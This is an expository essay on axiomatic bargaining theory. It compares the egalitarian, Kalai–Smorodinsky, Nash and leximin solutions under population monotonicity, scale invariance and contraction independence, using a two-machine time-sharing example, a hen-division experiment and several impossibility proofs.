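Without weak Pareto optimality, a rule can cap what anyone receives. Thomson (1984), in *Truncated Egalitarian solutions*, showed that the other four axioms allow few other rules. These rules select the egalitarian outcome in small problems and a fixed point in larger ones. The cap can differ between groups, but it cannot rise when a group grows. With a cap of 7 hours for two households and 5 hours for three, the households with the generator would get 7 hours each instead of 8, then 5 instead of 6, wasting some of the fuel.

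A rule that gave everyone half of the egalitarian gain would violate contraction independence. If we removed all the options that give anyone more than this half, the chosen outcome would still be available, but the rule would halve the gains again.

*Truncated Leximin solutions* (Driesen, 2016) formally sets out an exception for pairs whose egalitarian gain lies between their own cap and the highest cap for any group of three that includes them. For these pairs, the rule may favour one party at the other's expense, provided that both get at least the three-party cap. Population monotonicity allows this because a third party's arrival never leaves either of them with more than that cap.

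Two mild conditions can replace weak Pareto optimality. Driesen reports, citing Thomson's paper, that only the egalitarian solution remains if everyone must get more than zero and if multiplying all utilities by the same number must multiply the outcome by that number. The second condition, homogeneity, is the part of scale invariance that an egalitarian can accept, since changing every household's measure from hours to minutes should not alter who gets what. A fixed cap of 7 violates homogeneity because it would mean 7 hours on one scale and 7 minutes on the other.

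Symmetry makes the gains equal. Thomson (1983), in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions*, found that without it, the remaining axioms essentially lead to "monotone path" solutions when there are more than two parties, and allow somewhat more freedom when there are two. Such a rule gives each party a rising schedule of gains, and all parties move up their schedules together until they reach the limit of what is feasible. For example, a long-standing household might get 2 hours for every hour the others get until it has 10 hours, and equal increases after that. If the gains always stay in the same ratio, the rule is one of the proportional solutions that Kalai introduced in 1977. Newcomers without resources can only move the incumbents down their schedules, so no incumbent gains from their arrival, however unequal the schedules are.

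Continuity plays a smaller role. The other four axioms are also satisfied by a rule that uses the egalitarian solution for groups of three or more and, for pairs, the leximin solution, which helps the worst-off first and then the next worst-off. If A can have up to one unit of time on its own machine and B up to half a unit on another, this rule gives A 1 unit and B 1/2, while the egalitarian solution gives each 1/2. When a third party arrives, the rule gives everyone equal gains, which cannot be more than A or B had before.

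### A second route through weak stability

*Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) replaces contraction independence with weak stability and again finds that only the egalitarian solution satisfies all the axioms, so someone who doubts contraction independence can still arrive at the egalitarian solution. Weak stability requires that when some parties leave with the utilities they received, the others get at least what they had. The stronger condition, stability, requires that they get exactly what they had.

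In the example with two machines and four parties, the egalitarian solution gives each party a third of a unit. Suppose A, C and D leave with their shares. A's share takes up a third of machine 1, the only machine B uses, so B can now have up to two thirds of a unit. The egalitarian solution gives B that full amount. This violates stability but not weak stability, since B gains.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a departure of this kind can hurt those who stay. Suppose only B leaves, keeping its third of machine 1. A could now get at most 2/3, while C and D, which use only machine 2, could each still get up to a full unit. The solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum, so C and D get 3/8 each and A falls from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the agreed division is still feasible and nobody has asked for more. The egalitarian solution leaves A, C and D at 1/3 each.

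Weak stability gives the same result as stability whenever every weakly optimal point in the feasible set is also strictly optimal. The difference therefore matters only where the egalitarian solution leaves gains unused. In those cases, the parties who stay may have a reason to reopen the agreement, but doing so makes none of them worse off.

### Strong monotonicity, when everyone's options expand

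Kalai's derivation of the rule starts from strong monotonicity, under which no expansion of the feasible set hurts anybody. It does not involve newcomers.

A short proof shows why the solution must equalize gains. Let x again be the egalitarian gain in S, and consider the smaller problem that contains every point at which nobody gets more than x. Free disposal places this problem inside S. The problem is also symmetric, so weak Pareto optimality and symmetry give everyone x. Expanding it to S hurts nobody, so everyone gets at least x in S.

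We can show that nobody gets more than x by adding to S a point at which everyone gets x + ε, for some small positive ε, along with the lotteries and lower points that come with it. By the same reasoning as before, everyone gets at least x + ε in the enlarged problem. No option there gives anyone more without giving someone else less, so everyone gets exactly x + ε. Enlarging the problem made nobody worse off, so nobody had more than x + ε in S. This holds however small ε is, so everyone gets exactly x in S.

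Strong monotonicity is useful in practice because it leaves no party with a motive to block the discovery of new options. In the earlier example, adding the option (1.2, 0) moved the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from (0.7, 0.7) to about (0.75, 0.63), so party 2 would have wanted to block that option. The egalitarian outcome stays at (0.7, 0.7). *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) studies fair machine learning as a bargaining problem between groups, where strong monotonicity means that a wider choice of models never makes the chosen model worse for any group.

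Under the egalitarian solution, the order of negotiation also doesn't matter. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* notes that Kalai called this requirement "step-by-step negotiations". The parties first settle a smaller problem, then use that settlement as the disagreement point when they bargain over whatever else has become available. Suppose the two parties settle on (0.7, 0.7) before they consider the option (1.2, 0). No new option is better for both of them, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution they would stay where they are. Had they considered everything at once, they would have ended at (0.75, 0.63). Party 1 would therefore want a single round of talks and party 2 would want two. The egalitarian solution gives (0.7, 0.7) either way, so they would have no reason to disagree about the number of rounds.

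Samet and Kalai extended the argument to games in which smaller groups can also achieve gains by themselves. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones, so the argument does not depend on assuming that gains require everyone's agreement.

### Can anyone compare the gains?

All of this assumes a common scale. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a central split in bargaining theory over what utilities mean. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions presuppose that utilities are numbers that only represent preferences, while the egalitarian solution presupposes that they measure something definite, such as willingness to pay.

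The egalitarian solution depends on the scale used to measure each party's gains. With only A, B and C present on the two machines, each gets half a unit of time under both the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. If we double the numbers on A's scale, so that an hour of A's job counts as 2, equal gains require B and C to run for twice as long as A. The egalitarian solution then gives A 1/3 of a unit and B and C 2/3 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves everyone at 1/2.

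As with the doubled numbers in the tariff negotiation, the change is absurd if A only switched units and fair if A's job really does twice as much good per hour. The model contains only the numbers, so it is the same in both cases. Scale invariance means treating both as a change of notation, whereas under the egalitarian solution both count as a change in benefit.

Parties can also easily exploit the rule if they supply their own numbers. A could raise its share to 2/3 and reduce B's and C's to 1/3 each by halving its scale instead of doubling it. The egalitarian solution therefore needs a measure that the parties do not control, such as hours of light or money received.

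A mistaken scale undermines equality more than population monotonicity. If A's numbers are twice what they should be, the egalitarian solution gives A half of everyone else's true gain, which is a proportional solution. No incumbent gains from an arrival under a proportional solution, so the axiom still holds as long as the scale stays fixed. It can fail if someone corrects the scale when a newcomer arrives. Suppose A and B alone would get 1/3 and 2/3 under the doubled scale. If C's arrival prompts a correction and all three then get 1/2, A gains from the arrival.

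Driesen defends comparing utilities between people as part of how people actually bargain. Two people who start from incompatible demands and make concessions may well decide what to concede by how much the other seemed to lose in their last concession. He also cites a 1974 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen found that their subjects compared utilities.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, go further and hold that any theory of compromise requires such comparisons. They propose to build the scale from rankings alone. A policy's value to a party is the share of all possible policies that the party does not prefer to it, and the best compromise between two parties maximizes the smaller of the two values. One of their examples uses the same utility functions as the second row of the tariff table, where the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. With these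 utilities, the egalitarian solution sets the tariff at 0.38. On their proposed scale, a tariff of t is worth 1 − t to the Union and t to the candidate, so the compromise is 0.50.

This method removes the arbitrary unit, but someone still has to decide how to weight the policies. Weighting all tariffs equally puts half of them below 0.50. If negotiators gave more weight to differences between low tariffs, so that half of the total weight fell below 0.20, the compromise would be 0.20. The method also discards the utilities' information about attitudes to risk.

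Scale invariance may not avoid comparisons between people either. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* questions a textbook's assurance that solutions unaffected by changes of units involve no such comparison. Giving each party the same fraction of its ideal treats them equally only if reaching the ideal matters as much for one party as for another. Peitler, who favours a rule based on such fractions, accepts this and says that people can meaningfully compare how close each comes to their best outcome. The dispute is then about which comparison to trust. If one household gets 6 of a possible 12 hours of light and its neighbour gets 12 of a possible 24, they are equal as fractions of the ideal, but the first household has half as many hours.

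### How people divide hens

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested several of these axioms on 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each round, participants had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens with a new anonymous partner. The hens laid eggs, and each egg earned a euro cent in Paris or a yen in Tokyo. Participants could send offers and messages freely, and a simulator showed what each side would earn from any division. If they failed to agree, each kept a fixed number of hens. The task had twelve versions, which differed in the eggs per hen, the hens each side kept after disagreement, and the taxes on high earnings.

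When every hen laid one egg, 94 of the 105 pairs took equal numbers of hens. In the next version, one side's hens laid two eggs each. Scale invariance implies that both sides should still take 75 hens. Instead, most of the pairs that reached an agreement gave 50 hens to the side with the better layers and 100 to the other, so that each side earned 100. Across all versions, each extra egg per hen on a participant's own farm was associated with about 16 fewer hens for that participant, and each extra egg per hen on the partner's farm with about 20 more.

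The results gave more support to contraction independence. A tax that left the usual agreement available generally did not significantly change participants' earnings. In the two versions where the tax made that agreement unavailable, the taxed side earned about 11 units less, as expected under monotonicity. Navarro and Veszteg conclude that their data reject scale invariance and support efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and monotonicity.

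That is nearly the egalitarian's list, but the participants did not quite follow the egalitarian solution. In the version where one side's hens laid twice as many eggs, each side kept 30 hens if they disagreed, worth 60 to the side with the better layers and 30 to the other. Equalizing gains over disagreement would have given 60 hens to the side with the better layers and 90 to the other. The participants more often equalized total earnings. When each side kept 60 hens after disagreement, 53 per cent of the agreements left someone with less than they would have earned without an agreement.

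Equal division of earnings was the most common agreement overall. The "deal-me-out" solution was closest to the agreements on average, followed by the egalitarian solution. Deal-me-out divides earnings equally unless that would leave someone worse off than under disagreement. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the partner gets the rest. When disagreement gives everyone zero, equal division, deal-me-out and the egalitarian solution coincide, so this part of the evidence does not count against equal gains in the problems considered here.

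A defender of scale invariance can fairly object that if hens lay twice as many eggs, they bring in twice as much money, which is more than a change of units. The experiment shows that people care about real differences in benefit when they can see them, but not how they would treat numbers that only represent preferences. Navarro and Veszteg note that in earlier experiments, the tendency towards equal payoffs seemed to depend on what bargainers knew about each other's payoffs. Their own experiment also involved only two-person bargaining, and nobody joined a pair that had already reached an agreement, so the results bear on the choice between scale invariance and contraction independence but do not test population monotonicity.

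## The case for Nash, and how a newcomer can benefit an incumbent under it

The egalitarian solution violates scale invariance, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates contraction independence. The Nash solution satisfies both and is strictly Pareto optimal for groups of any size. But it violates population monotonicity, so an incumbent can gain when a newcomer joins without adding any resources. People who favour the Nash solution usually accept this because they think a person's claim should carry less weight the more people would have to give up gains to meet it.

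### Two arrivals on two machines

In the two-machine example, A's job needs both machines at once, B's needs machine 1, and C's and D's need machine 2. While only A and B are present, B can use machine 1 whenever A doesn't, so b = 1 − a. The Nash solution maximizes a(1 − a), which gives each of them 1/2.

When C joins, B and C can both run whenever A does not, so each runs for 1 − a and the product is a(1 − a)². Its slope, (1 − a)(1 − 3a), is positive until a reaches 1/3 and negative after that. The product is therefore largest when A gets 1/3 and B and C get 2/3 each.

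When D joins, C and D have to divide the time A leaves on machine 2. The product is largest if they split it equally, so each gets (1 − a)/2. B still gets 1 − a. The product is now a(1 − a)³/4, which peaks at a = 1/4.

| Parties present | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| A, B and C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | – |
| A, B, C and D | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

B gains twice, although neither newcomer brings a machine or has any use for machine 1. Both gains violate population monotonicity. A loses each time, and C loses when D arrives.

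Conversely, if D gives up its claim, its time on machine 2 returns to the common pool, yet B falls from 3/4 to 2/3 because fewer parties want machine 2, which B never uses.

A departure can also hurt someone when nobody needs two things at once. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (Abebe, Cole and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that we can describe with three people and three houses. Each person can have at most one house, or a lottery over several.

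| Person | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Nash solution gives house 1 to Ann, house 2 to Ben and house 3 to Cal. If Cal leaves, there are two equally likely outcomes. Either Ann gets house 2 and Ben gets house 3, or Ann gets house 1 and Ben gets house 2. Ann's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.5, while Ben's falls from 2 to 1.5. Cal's presence had protected Ben, because moving Ben to house 3 would have meant taking it from Cal. Both examples involve several different goods, and *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) found no such violation when people divide a single good.

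### Why time moves from A to B

Network engineers know the Nash solution as proportional fairness. *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP* defines an allocation as proportionally fair if no feasible change makes the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses.

Suppose A, B and C each have half a unit of time. Taking 0.01 of a unit from A reduces its time by 2 per cent and gives B and C 2 per cent more each. Their combined gains exceed A's loss, so the Nash outcome gives A less than half. At 1/3 for A and 2/3 each for B and C, the same transfer would take 3 per cent from A and give B and C 1.5 per cent each. The gains would then only equal the loss, so the transfers stop there. Before C arrived, only B would have gained from A's loss, so equal halves were already in balance.

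We can also describe the outcome as a market. Each party has one token to spend on machine time, and prices are set so that the parties buy no more than the machines can supply. When A and B are the only parties, machine 2 is free because it stands idle half the time. Machine 1 costs 2 tokens per unit, so each party can afford half a unit.

When C arrives, both machines cost 1.5 tokens per unit. A full unit of running time now costs A 3 tokens, so its one token buys only a third of a unit. Because A spends half its token on machine 2, it has less to spend on machine 1, whose price falls from 2 to 1.5. B can then buy 2/3 of a unit. When D arrives, the price of machine 2 rises to 8/3 and the price of machine 1 falls to 4/3, so B can buy 3/4 of a unit. Abebe and colleagues use prices of a similar kind to check Nash outcomes in their matching problems.

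With A, B and C present, each party gets 2/3 of a unit of machine time in total. A's job runs for half as long as the others because it occupies two machines. *Throughput and Delay Analysis of Wireless Random Access Networks* (2008) describes the same pattern in networks, where traffic that travels further uses more resources. Equal data rates therefore give long-distance users more of the network. Under proportional fairness, users get equal shares of the network's resources, so short-distance users can send more and the network carries more traffic overall.

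### Keeping both axioms

Nash's theorem gives another reason to accept B's gain. Kıbrıs proves it for two parties, and the same argument works for any number n:

1. By scale invariance, we can choose units in which the Nash outcome gives everyone 1.
2. No point in the feasible set S can then have a total utility above n. If one did, a small move towards it from (1, …, 1) would raise the product, because near that point the product rises whenever the sum does.
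3. S therefore lies inside the larger problem in which the parties can divide a total of n in any way they like. That problem is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto optimality give everyone 1.
4. The point (1, …, 1) is still available when we cut the larger problem down to S. By contraction independence, it remains the outcome.

The proof assumes only weak Pareto optimality, but the resulting rule, the Nash solution, is strictly Pareto optimal. No rule can satisfy weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, contraction independence and population monotonicity together, because the first four leave only the Nash solution, which violates the fifth in the machine example. Someone who refuses to compare utilities and thinks that removing unchosen options should not change the outcome has to accept that a newcomer can benefit some incumbents.

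The Nash solution also has support from stability, an axiom about departures that Thomson (2020) calls consistency in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*. Lensberg proved in 1988 that only the Nash solution satisfies stability together with Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and continuity.

None of this will persuade an egalitarian who rejects scale invariance, or a supporter of Kalai–Smorodinsky who sides with Luce and Raiffa against contraction independence. The argument that numbers should count suits them better, since it can appeal to people who accept neither axiom.

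### Should numbers count?

When A, B and C are all present, B and C can run at the same time, but neither can run while A does. The time must therefore be divided between A and the pair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give half to A and half to the pair, the same split as when only A and B were present. The Nash solution gives one third to A and two thirds to the pair.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* objects that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can give two players less influence when they share an aim than when they want different things. In its example, three players divide a surplus of 1. If all three want different things, each receives a third under either solution, so any two of them together receive two thirds. If two of them have exactly the same aim, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution devotes half of the surplus to that aim, while the Nash solution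 devotes two thirds.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) turn this into a general requirement. In their model, a group divides time among several outcomes, and each member either likes or dislikes each outcome. The machines fit this model if the outcomes are running A, running B with C, and running B with D. Suppose the group splits into camps, and no outcome is liked by members of two different camps. The requirement is that a member's share may depend on the size of the other camps, but not on how much the members of those camps agree with one another. The Nash solution meets this requirement, but the leximin solution, the version of egalitarianism they study, does not.

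Under the Nash solution, A gets a third of the time against B and C, who can run together, and also against C and D, who cannot. In general, A gets 1/n of the time when n parties are present, including A. Under the other two rules, A gets more when the others can run together, so its share is a half against B and C but only a third against C and D.

Aziz and colleagues also show that under the Nash solution, no group could make all its members better off by pooling their shares of the time. If each of the four parties controls a quarter of the time, B, C and D together control three quarters. They could run B throughout that time and divide machine 2 equally between C and D, which would give them 3/4, 3/8 and 3/8, the same as under the Nash solution. If everyone got a third instead, all three could object that they would do better by pooling their time.

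This argument assumes that each party is entitled to an equal part of the time. Anyone who denies that entitlements should shrink as the group grows won't accept that assumption. In a pure bargaining problem, B, C and D could do nothing without A's consent, so the objection shows what they might deserve, not what they could enforce.

Because the Nash solution counts everyone, it also gives people a reason to take part. Suppose C may use machine 2 whenever it is idle, even if the rule takes no account of C. While A and B have half a unit each, C can also run for half a unit. If C asks to be counted, it still gets half under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but 2/3 under the Nash solution. Aziz and colleagues prove that in their model, taking part under the Nash solution always makes a person strictly better off, unless that person would have been fully satisfied without taking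 part. Under leximin, a person gains nothing by taking part if another member already has exactly the same preferences.

They accept that numbers need not always count. If a club must offer its members some important training, it makes sense to treat a group with identical timetables as one person. But they think numbers should count when a public broadcaster divides its airtime. Suppose 99 viewers speak one language and one viewer speaks another. The Nash solution gives the single viewer's language 1 per cent of the airtime, while the other two rules give it half. Many people would find the first figure too low and the second too high. Maximizing total viewing time would give that language nothing, so the Nash solution protects a lone viewer, though only in proportion to their share of the audience.

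A new arrival shifts the outcome only if it changes the balance between the camps. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) proves that if two separate groups would each choose the same mixture under the Nash solution, the merged group chooses it too.

Because the Nash solution responds to the number of parties, someone has to decide who counts as one. Suppose A, B and C are present, and A names a second beneficiary who gains whenever A's job runs. The Nash product is then proportional to a²(1 − a)², where a is A's share of the time, and that share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The extra name would change nothing under the egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The parties must not control the measure of benefit under the egalitarian solution or the list of parties under the Nash solution.

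### Who pays for B's gain?

The simplest defence of B's gain is that it harms no newcomer. Once A drops to a third, machine 1 is free for two thirds of the time, and only B can use it. Keeping B at a half would leave the machine idle for a sixth of the time and help nobody. C gets 2/3 of a unit, compared with 1/2 under either of the other rules.

A's loss is a premise of this defence, but A loses only because B can gain. Suppose B's job could never use more than half a unit. When C arrived, A and C would share machine 2 equally, and all three parties would have a half, so A would lose nothing. Similarly, if B could never use more than 2/3, D's arrival would leave A at 1/3, the same as C and D.

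A therefore gives up time because doing so now helps two parties at once, and one of them, B, is an incumbent whose position was never under threat. This is hard to justify on grounds of solidarity, since B gains from A's loss when someone with a new claim arrives. A defender of the Nash solution would answer that B had only half the time in the first place because A stood in its way. An even split was reasonable when A blocked one party, but A now blocks two, so its claim to half the time is weaker against both of them.

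### Whom would the incumbents admit?

The three rules give incumbents different reasons to welcome or oppose a newcomer. The table shows how much running time each incumbent gains or loses.

| Arrival | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C joins A and B | Nash | −1/6 | +1/6 | – |
| C joins A and B | Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian | 0 | 0 | – |
| D joins A, B and C | Nash | −1/12 | +1/12 | −7/24 |
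| D joins A, B and C | Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

Under the Nash solution, B wants both newcomers admitted and A wants both kept out. Once admitted, C wants to keep D out but would welcome another party that used only machine 1, because that would raise C from 2/3 to 3/4. B and C each want the other's machine to become more crowded.

If the incumbents control admission, they will be tempted to choose newcomers who are useful allies, regardless of the merit of their claims. B also has a reason to pay D to stay, while A and C have a reason to pay D to leave. This is probably the strongest practical objection to the Nash solution, since the parties end up arguing about who belongs to the group as part of arguing about how to divide the time.

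Under the other two rules, no incumbent can gain from a newcomer who brings no resources, so nobody has a reason to recruit or support one. C's arrival takes nothing from A and B, so they can be indifferent to it, but D's arrival lowers each of the three incumbents' payoffs by a sixth of a unit, so all three would vote against admitting D. Under the Nash solution, D would at least have B's support. Population monotonicity prevents incumbents from splitting into factions over a newcomer, but it can do so by giving them all a reason to oppose the newcomer.

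They might even be able to pay D to leave. Suppose each party puts the same price on running time. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, D's departure would give A, B and C half a unit more in total and cost D only a third of a unit, so the three could compensate D and still gain. Under the Nash solution, A and C would gain 3/8 of a unit between them, but D would lose the same amount and B would lose 1/12, so no payment could make all four better off.

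Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, studies a less obvious manoeuvre in which one party withdraws, the others apply the rule without it, and one of them then shares its allotment with the party that left. He points out that if the rule is efficient, the pair can profit only when some third party is worse off than before, which violates population monotonicity. This suggests that the Nash solution should be the one vulnerable to the manoeuvre.

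In the example with four parties, the opposite is true. Suppose B withdraws under the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution. A, C and D still get a third of a unit each, because they are competing for machine 2. Machine 1 is then idle two thirds of the time, and whoever holds that time can give it to B without losing anything, so B ends up with 2/3 of a unit instead of 1/3. Thomson's argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to efficient rules, and these two solutions left machine 1 partly idle even before B withdrew. Under the Nash solution, no pair can gain from such a withdrawal in this example. A and B already use all of machine 1 between them, and any other pair would have too little time on one of the machines to match what it had before.

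## Whether sharing the burden means leaving gains unused

The Nash solution never gives a party less than it could have had without reducing anyone else's share, but both population-monotonic solutions sometimes do. When all four parties share the two machines, those two solutions leave machine 1 idle for a third of the time, although B could use it without taking time from the others. If ten parties including A needed machine 2, each of them would get a tenth of a unit, as would B, and machine 1 would be idle 80 per cent of the time.

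Lensberg gives a more extreme example of the egalitarian solution leaving gains unused. Three parties can get up to 1, 2 and 3 units of utility respectively, whatever the others get, but the egalitarian solution gives each of them only 1 unit. Before the party with the lowest maximum arrived, the other two would have had 2 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves no gains unused here, since all three can get their maximum, but it does no better than the egalitarian solution in the example of the two machines.

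The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that equality can require one person to have less even when nobody else gains from it. Thomson's two theorems do not rule out such outcomes, because they assume only weak Pareto optimality.

### Giving B the idle time

One repair is to let B use the idle time, as the leximin solution does. Lensberg describes how to find the leximin outcome. We raise everyone's utility equally until we reach the egalitarian outcome. We then hold fixed the parties who cannot gain without someone else losing, raise the others equally until they reach the next limit, and repeat until everyone is fixed. In the two-machine example, the first round stops at 1/3, when machine 2 is full. Only B can gain further, and the second round raises B's utility to 2/3.

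| Rule, with all four parties present | A | B | C | D | Machine 1 idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leximin | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Nash | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |

When D joins, the amount B gets under leximin rises from half a unit to two thirds. D brings no resources, so leximin violates population monotonicity.

B's gain is easier to defend under leximin than under the Nash solution, where A gives up time partly because B can use it. Under leximin, A drops to a third because three parties need machine 2, and it would drop just as far if B had no use for more time. When C joins A and B, leximin leaves A's and B's shares unchanged, while the Nash solution moves time from A to B.

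The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a similar extension. We choose units in which every ideal utility is 1, apply leximin, and convert back to the original units. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, credits this rule to Imai (1983) and notes that it is efficient in every problem. In another three-party example from Goel and Krishnaswamy, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 0.6, while the lexicographic version gives the third party 0.7 and the other two still get 0.6. On the two machines, every ideal utility is already 1, so the lexicographic version gives the same outcome as leximin, and B again gains from D's arrival.

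### Why every such repair fails

The conflict arises no matter how a rule hands out the idle time. Suppose a rule is symmetric, strictly Pareto optimal and population monotonic.

1. When A and B are alone, they share machine 1 and get half a unit each. B cannot gain when C and D arrive, so B gets at most 1/2 when all four are present.
2. When A, C and D are present without B, they share machine 2 and get a third each. A cannot gain when B arrives, so A gets at most 1/3 when all four are present.
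3. A and B therefore use at most 5/6 of machine 1 between them. B could use the rest at nobody's expense, so the outcome is not strictly Pareto optimal.

No rule can therefore have all three properties. In this example, though, population monotonicity and symmetry force machine 1 to be idle for only a sixth of the time, while the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave it idle for a third. A rule that made an exception only here, giving B half a unit, could still satisfy all of Thomson's axioms for Kalai–Smorodinsky except continuity.

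Sharing the burden can conflict with using all the gains when there are as few as three parties. Suppose machine 1 has 1.5 units of time, machine 2 has one, and no job can use more than one unit. A and B alone would get 3/4 each, and A and C alone would get 1/2 each. If no one may gain when another party joins, A can have at most 1/2 and B at most 3/4 when all three are present, which leaves a quarter of a unit on machine 1 that B could use. With only two parties there is no conflict, because a lone incumbent already has its ideal utility and cannot gain when someone joins.

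Giving up symmetry does not help when there are at least four potential parties. Suppose D has first choice, then A, then B. Before D arrives, A's job runs all the time and B's never runs. When D arrives, it takes all of machine 2, which stops A's job and leaves all of machine 1 to B.

Every other form of favouritism fails too. To show this, take any strictly optimal, population-monotonic rule and any four parties W, X, Y and Z. When two of them share one machine, they must use all of it, though perhaps unequally. Put X in A's position on the two machines, W in B's, and Y and Z in C's and D's. Neither X nor W can get more than it would if the two were alone. Since they must fill machine 1 between them, X gets exactly its two-party share against W.

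If W leaves, X cannot lose. So when X, Y and Z share one machine, X gets at least its two-party share against W, and so do Y and Z. These three two-party shares therefore add up to at most 1. The same argument applies with each of the four parties in W's role, so all the two-party shares add up to at most 4. But there are six pairs, and the shares in each pair add up to 1, so the total must be 6. Therefore no rule is both strictly Pareto optimal and population monotonic.

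Roth proved a related theorem for a fixed population in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979). With three or more parties, no strictly Pareto optimal and symmetric rule can ensure that nobody loses when the options expand and everyone's ideal utility stays the same.

His proof, adapted here to allow free disposal, compares two problems. In the smaller one, A and B share a machine and C has one to itself, so strict optimality gives C a full unit. In the larger one, the three parties can divide two units in any way that gives nobody more than one, so symmetry gives each of them 2/3. The larger problem contains every option in the smaller one and has the same ideal utilities, but C gets a third of a unit less.

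Roth's theorem does not imply the result about arrivals. In his smaller problem, a population-monotonic rule can give A and B half a unit each and C a full unit, since C would get no more on its own.

Without free disposal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can do much worse. In Roth's version of the smaller problem, the only options are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and lotteries over them. Only (0, 0, 0) gives all three parties the same fraction of their ideal payoffs, so the solution selects disagreement. Roth notes that the solution would be weakly optimal if parties could dispose of utility.

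### When utility can always be shifted

Someone who wants to keep population monotonicity can consider only problems in which any party can give up a little utility so that all the others gain. If a party could gain at nobody's expense in such a problem, it could pass on part of the gain and make everyone better off, so every weakly optimal outcome is also strictly optimal. Driesen points out in his paper on truncated leximin solutions that the egalitarian and leximin solutions coincide in these problems. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also strictly optimal there, so neither of these population-monotonic rules leaves gains unused.

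This restriction is reasonable when the parties can pay one another. But if shifting utility is very inefficient, the outcome may hardly improve. Suppose the jobs of B, C and D can also run on the other machine, at a tenth of their normal speed. The parties can now always shift some utility, and the egalitarian solution gives each of the four about 0.34 of a unit.

Machine 1 is no longer idle. C and D occupy it for about 0.31 of a unit of time but get only about 0.03 of a unit of useful running time from it. Compared with the leximin outcome on the original machines, B gives up about 0.32 of a unit so that each of the others gets about 0.01 more. The outcome is strictly Pareto optimal, but anyone who objected to leaving machine 1 idle will probably also object to this use of it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has much the same effect, giving A 0.32 and the others 0.35.

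### Promising a minimum

A defender of the egalitarian solution could instead treat its outcome as a promised minimum and let parties use whatever is left over. When D arrives, the minimums promised to A, B and C each fall from 1/2 to 1/3. B then takes the idle time and ends up with 2/3. The promised minimums satisfy population monotonicity, but the amounts the parties receive do not. A specification for an AI system can likewise distinguish a party's minimum score from the score it receives.

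The distinction matters if a fifth party, E, arrives and needs only machine 1. A, B and E can each have 1/3 of a unit on that machine, so the promises do not change. B's actual time falls from 2/3 to 1/3, but B has no complaint, because it was never promised the extra time.

Weak stability, the condition from *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution*, supports this reading because it lets parties who can still gain renegotiate their part of the agreement without risking any member's minimum. If they keep applying the egalitarian solution to what is left, they follow Lensberg's procedure and reach the leximin outcome.

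When the parties are promised a minimum, population monotonicity therefore holds for what they are owed but not for what they get. B still has a reason to welcome D, because D's arrival frees time on machine 1. The others could charge B for that time and share the proceeds, but such payments would let the parties shift utility, so they should have been part of the bargaining problem from the start. The egalitarian outcome of that problem would have left no gains unused.

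### Choosing leximin instead

The remaining option is to give up population monotonicity and adopt leximin openly. Lensberg proved a theorem in its favour in 1985, which reappears in his 1989 book with Thomson:

A rule satisfies strict Pareto optimality, anonymity, individual monotonicity and stability if and only if it is the leximin solution.

Individual monotonicity is weaker here than in the earlier list of axioms. It protects a party from losing only if the expansion leaves the combinations of utilities available to the others unchanged. The stronger version requires only that the others' ideal utilities stay the same. Roth's theorem shows that no solution can satisfy that version together with strict optimality and anonymity. In his example, A and B gain the option of each having a full unit at the same time, so the weaker version allows C to lose.

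Replacing individual monotonicity with scale invariance in this theorem gives the Nash solution. Lensberg also connects the two rules with a family of solutions that has a parameter ρ. When ρ is positive, the rule minimizes the sum of 1/x_i^ρ over the parties, which puts more weight on the worst-off as ρ rises. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as ρ falls to zero and leximin as ρ grows without limit. With all four parties on the two machines and ρ equal to 1, A gets 0.31 of a unit and B gets 0.69. Every rule in this range is strictly Pareto optimal, so none can be population monotonic. Under all of them, B gains when C and D arrive and gets between 2/3 and 3/4 of a unit.

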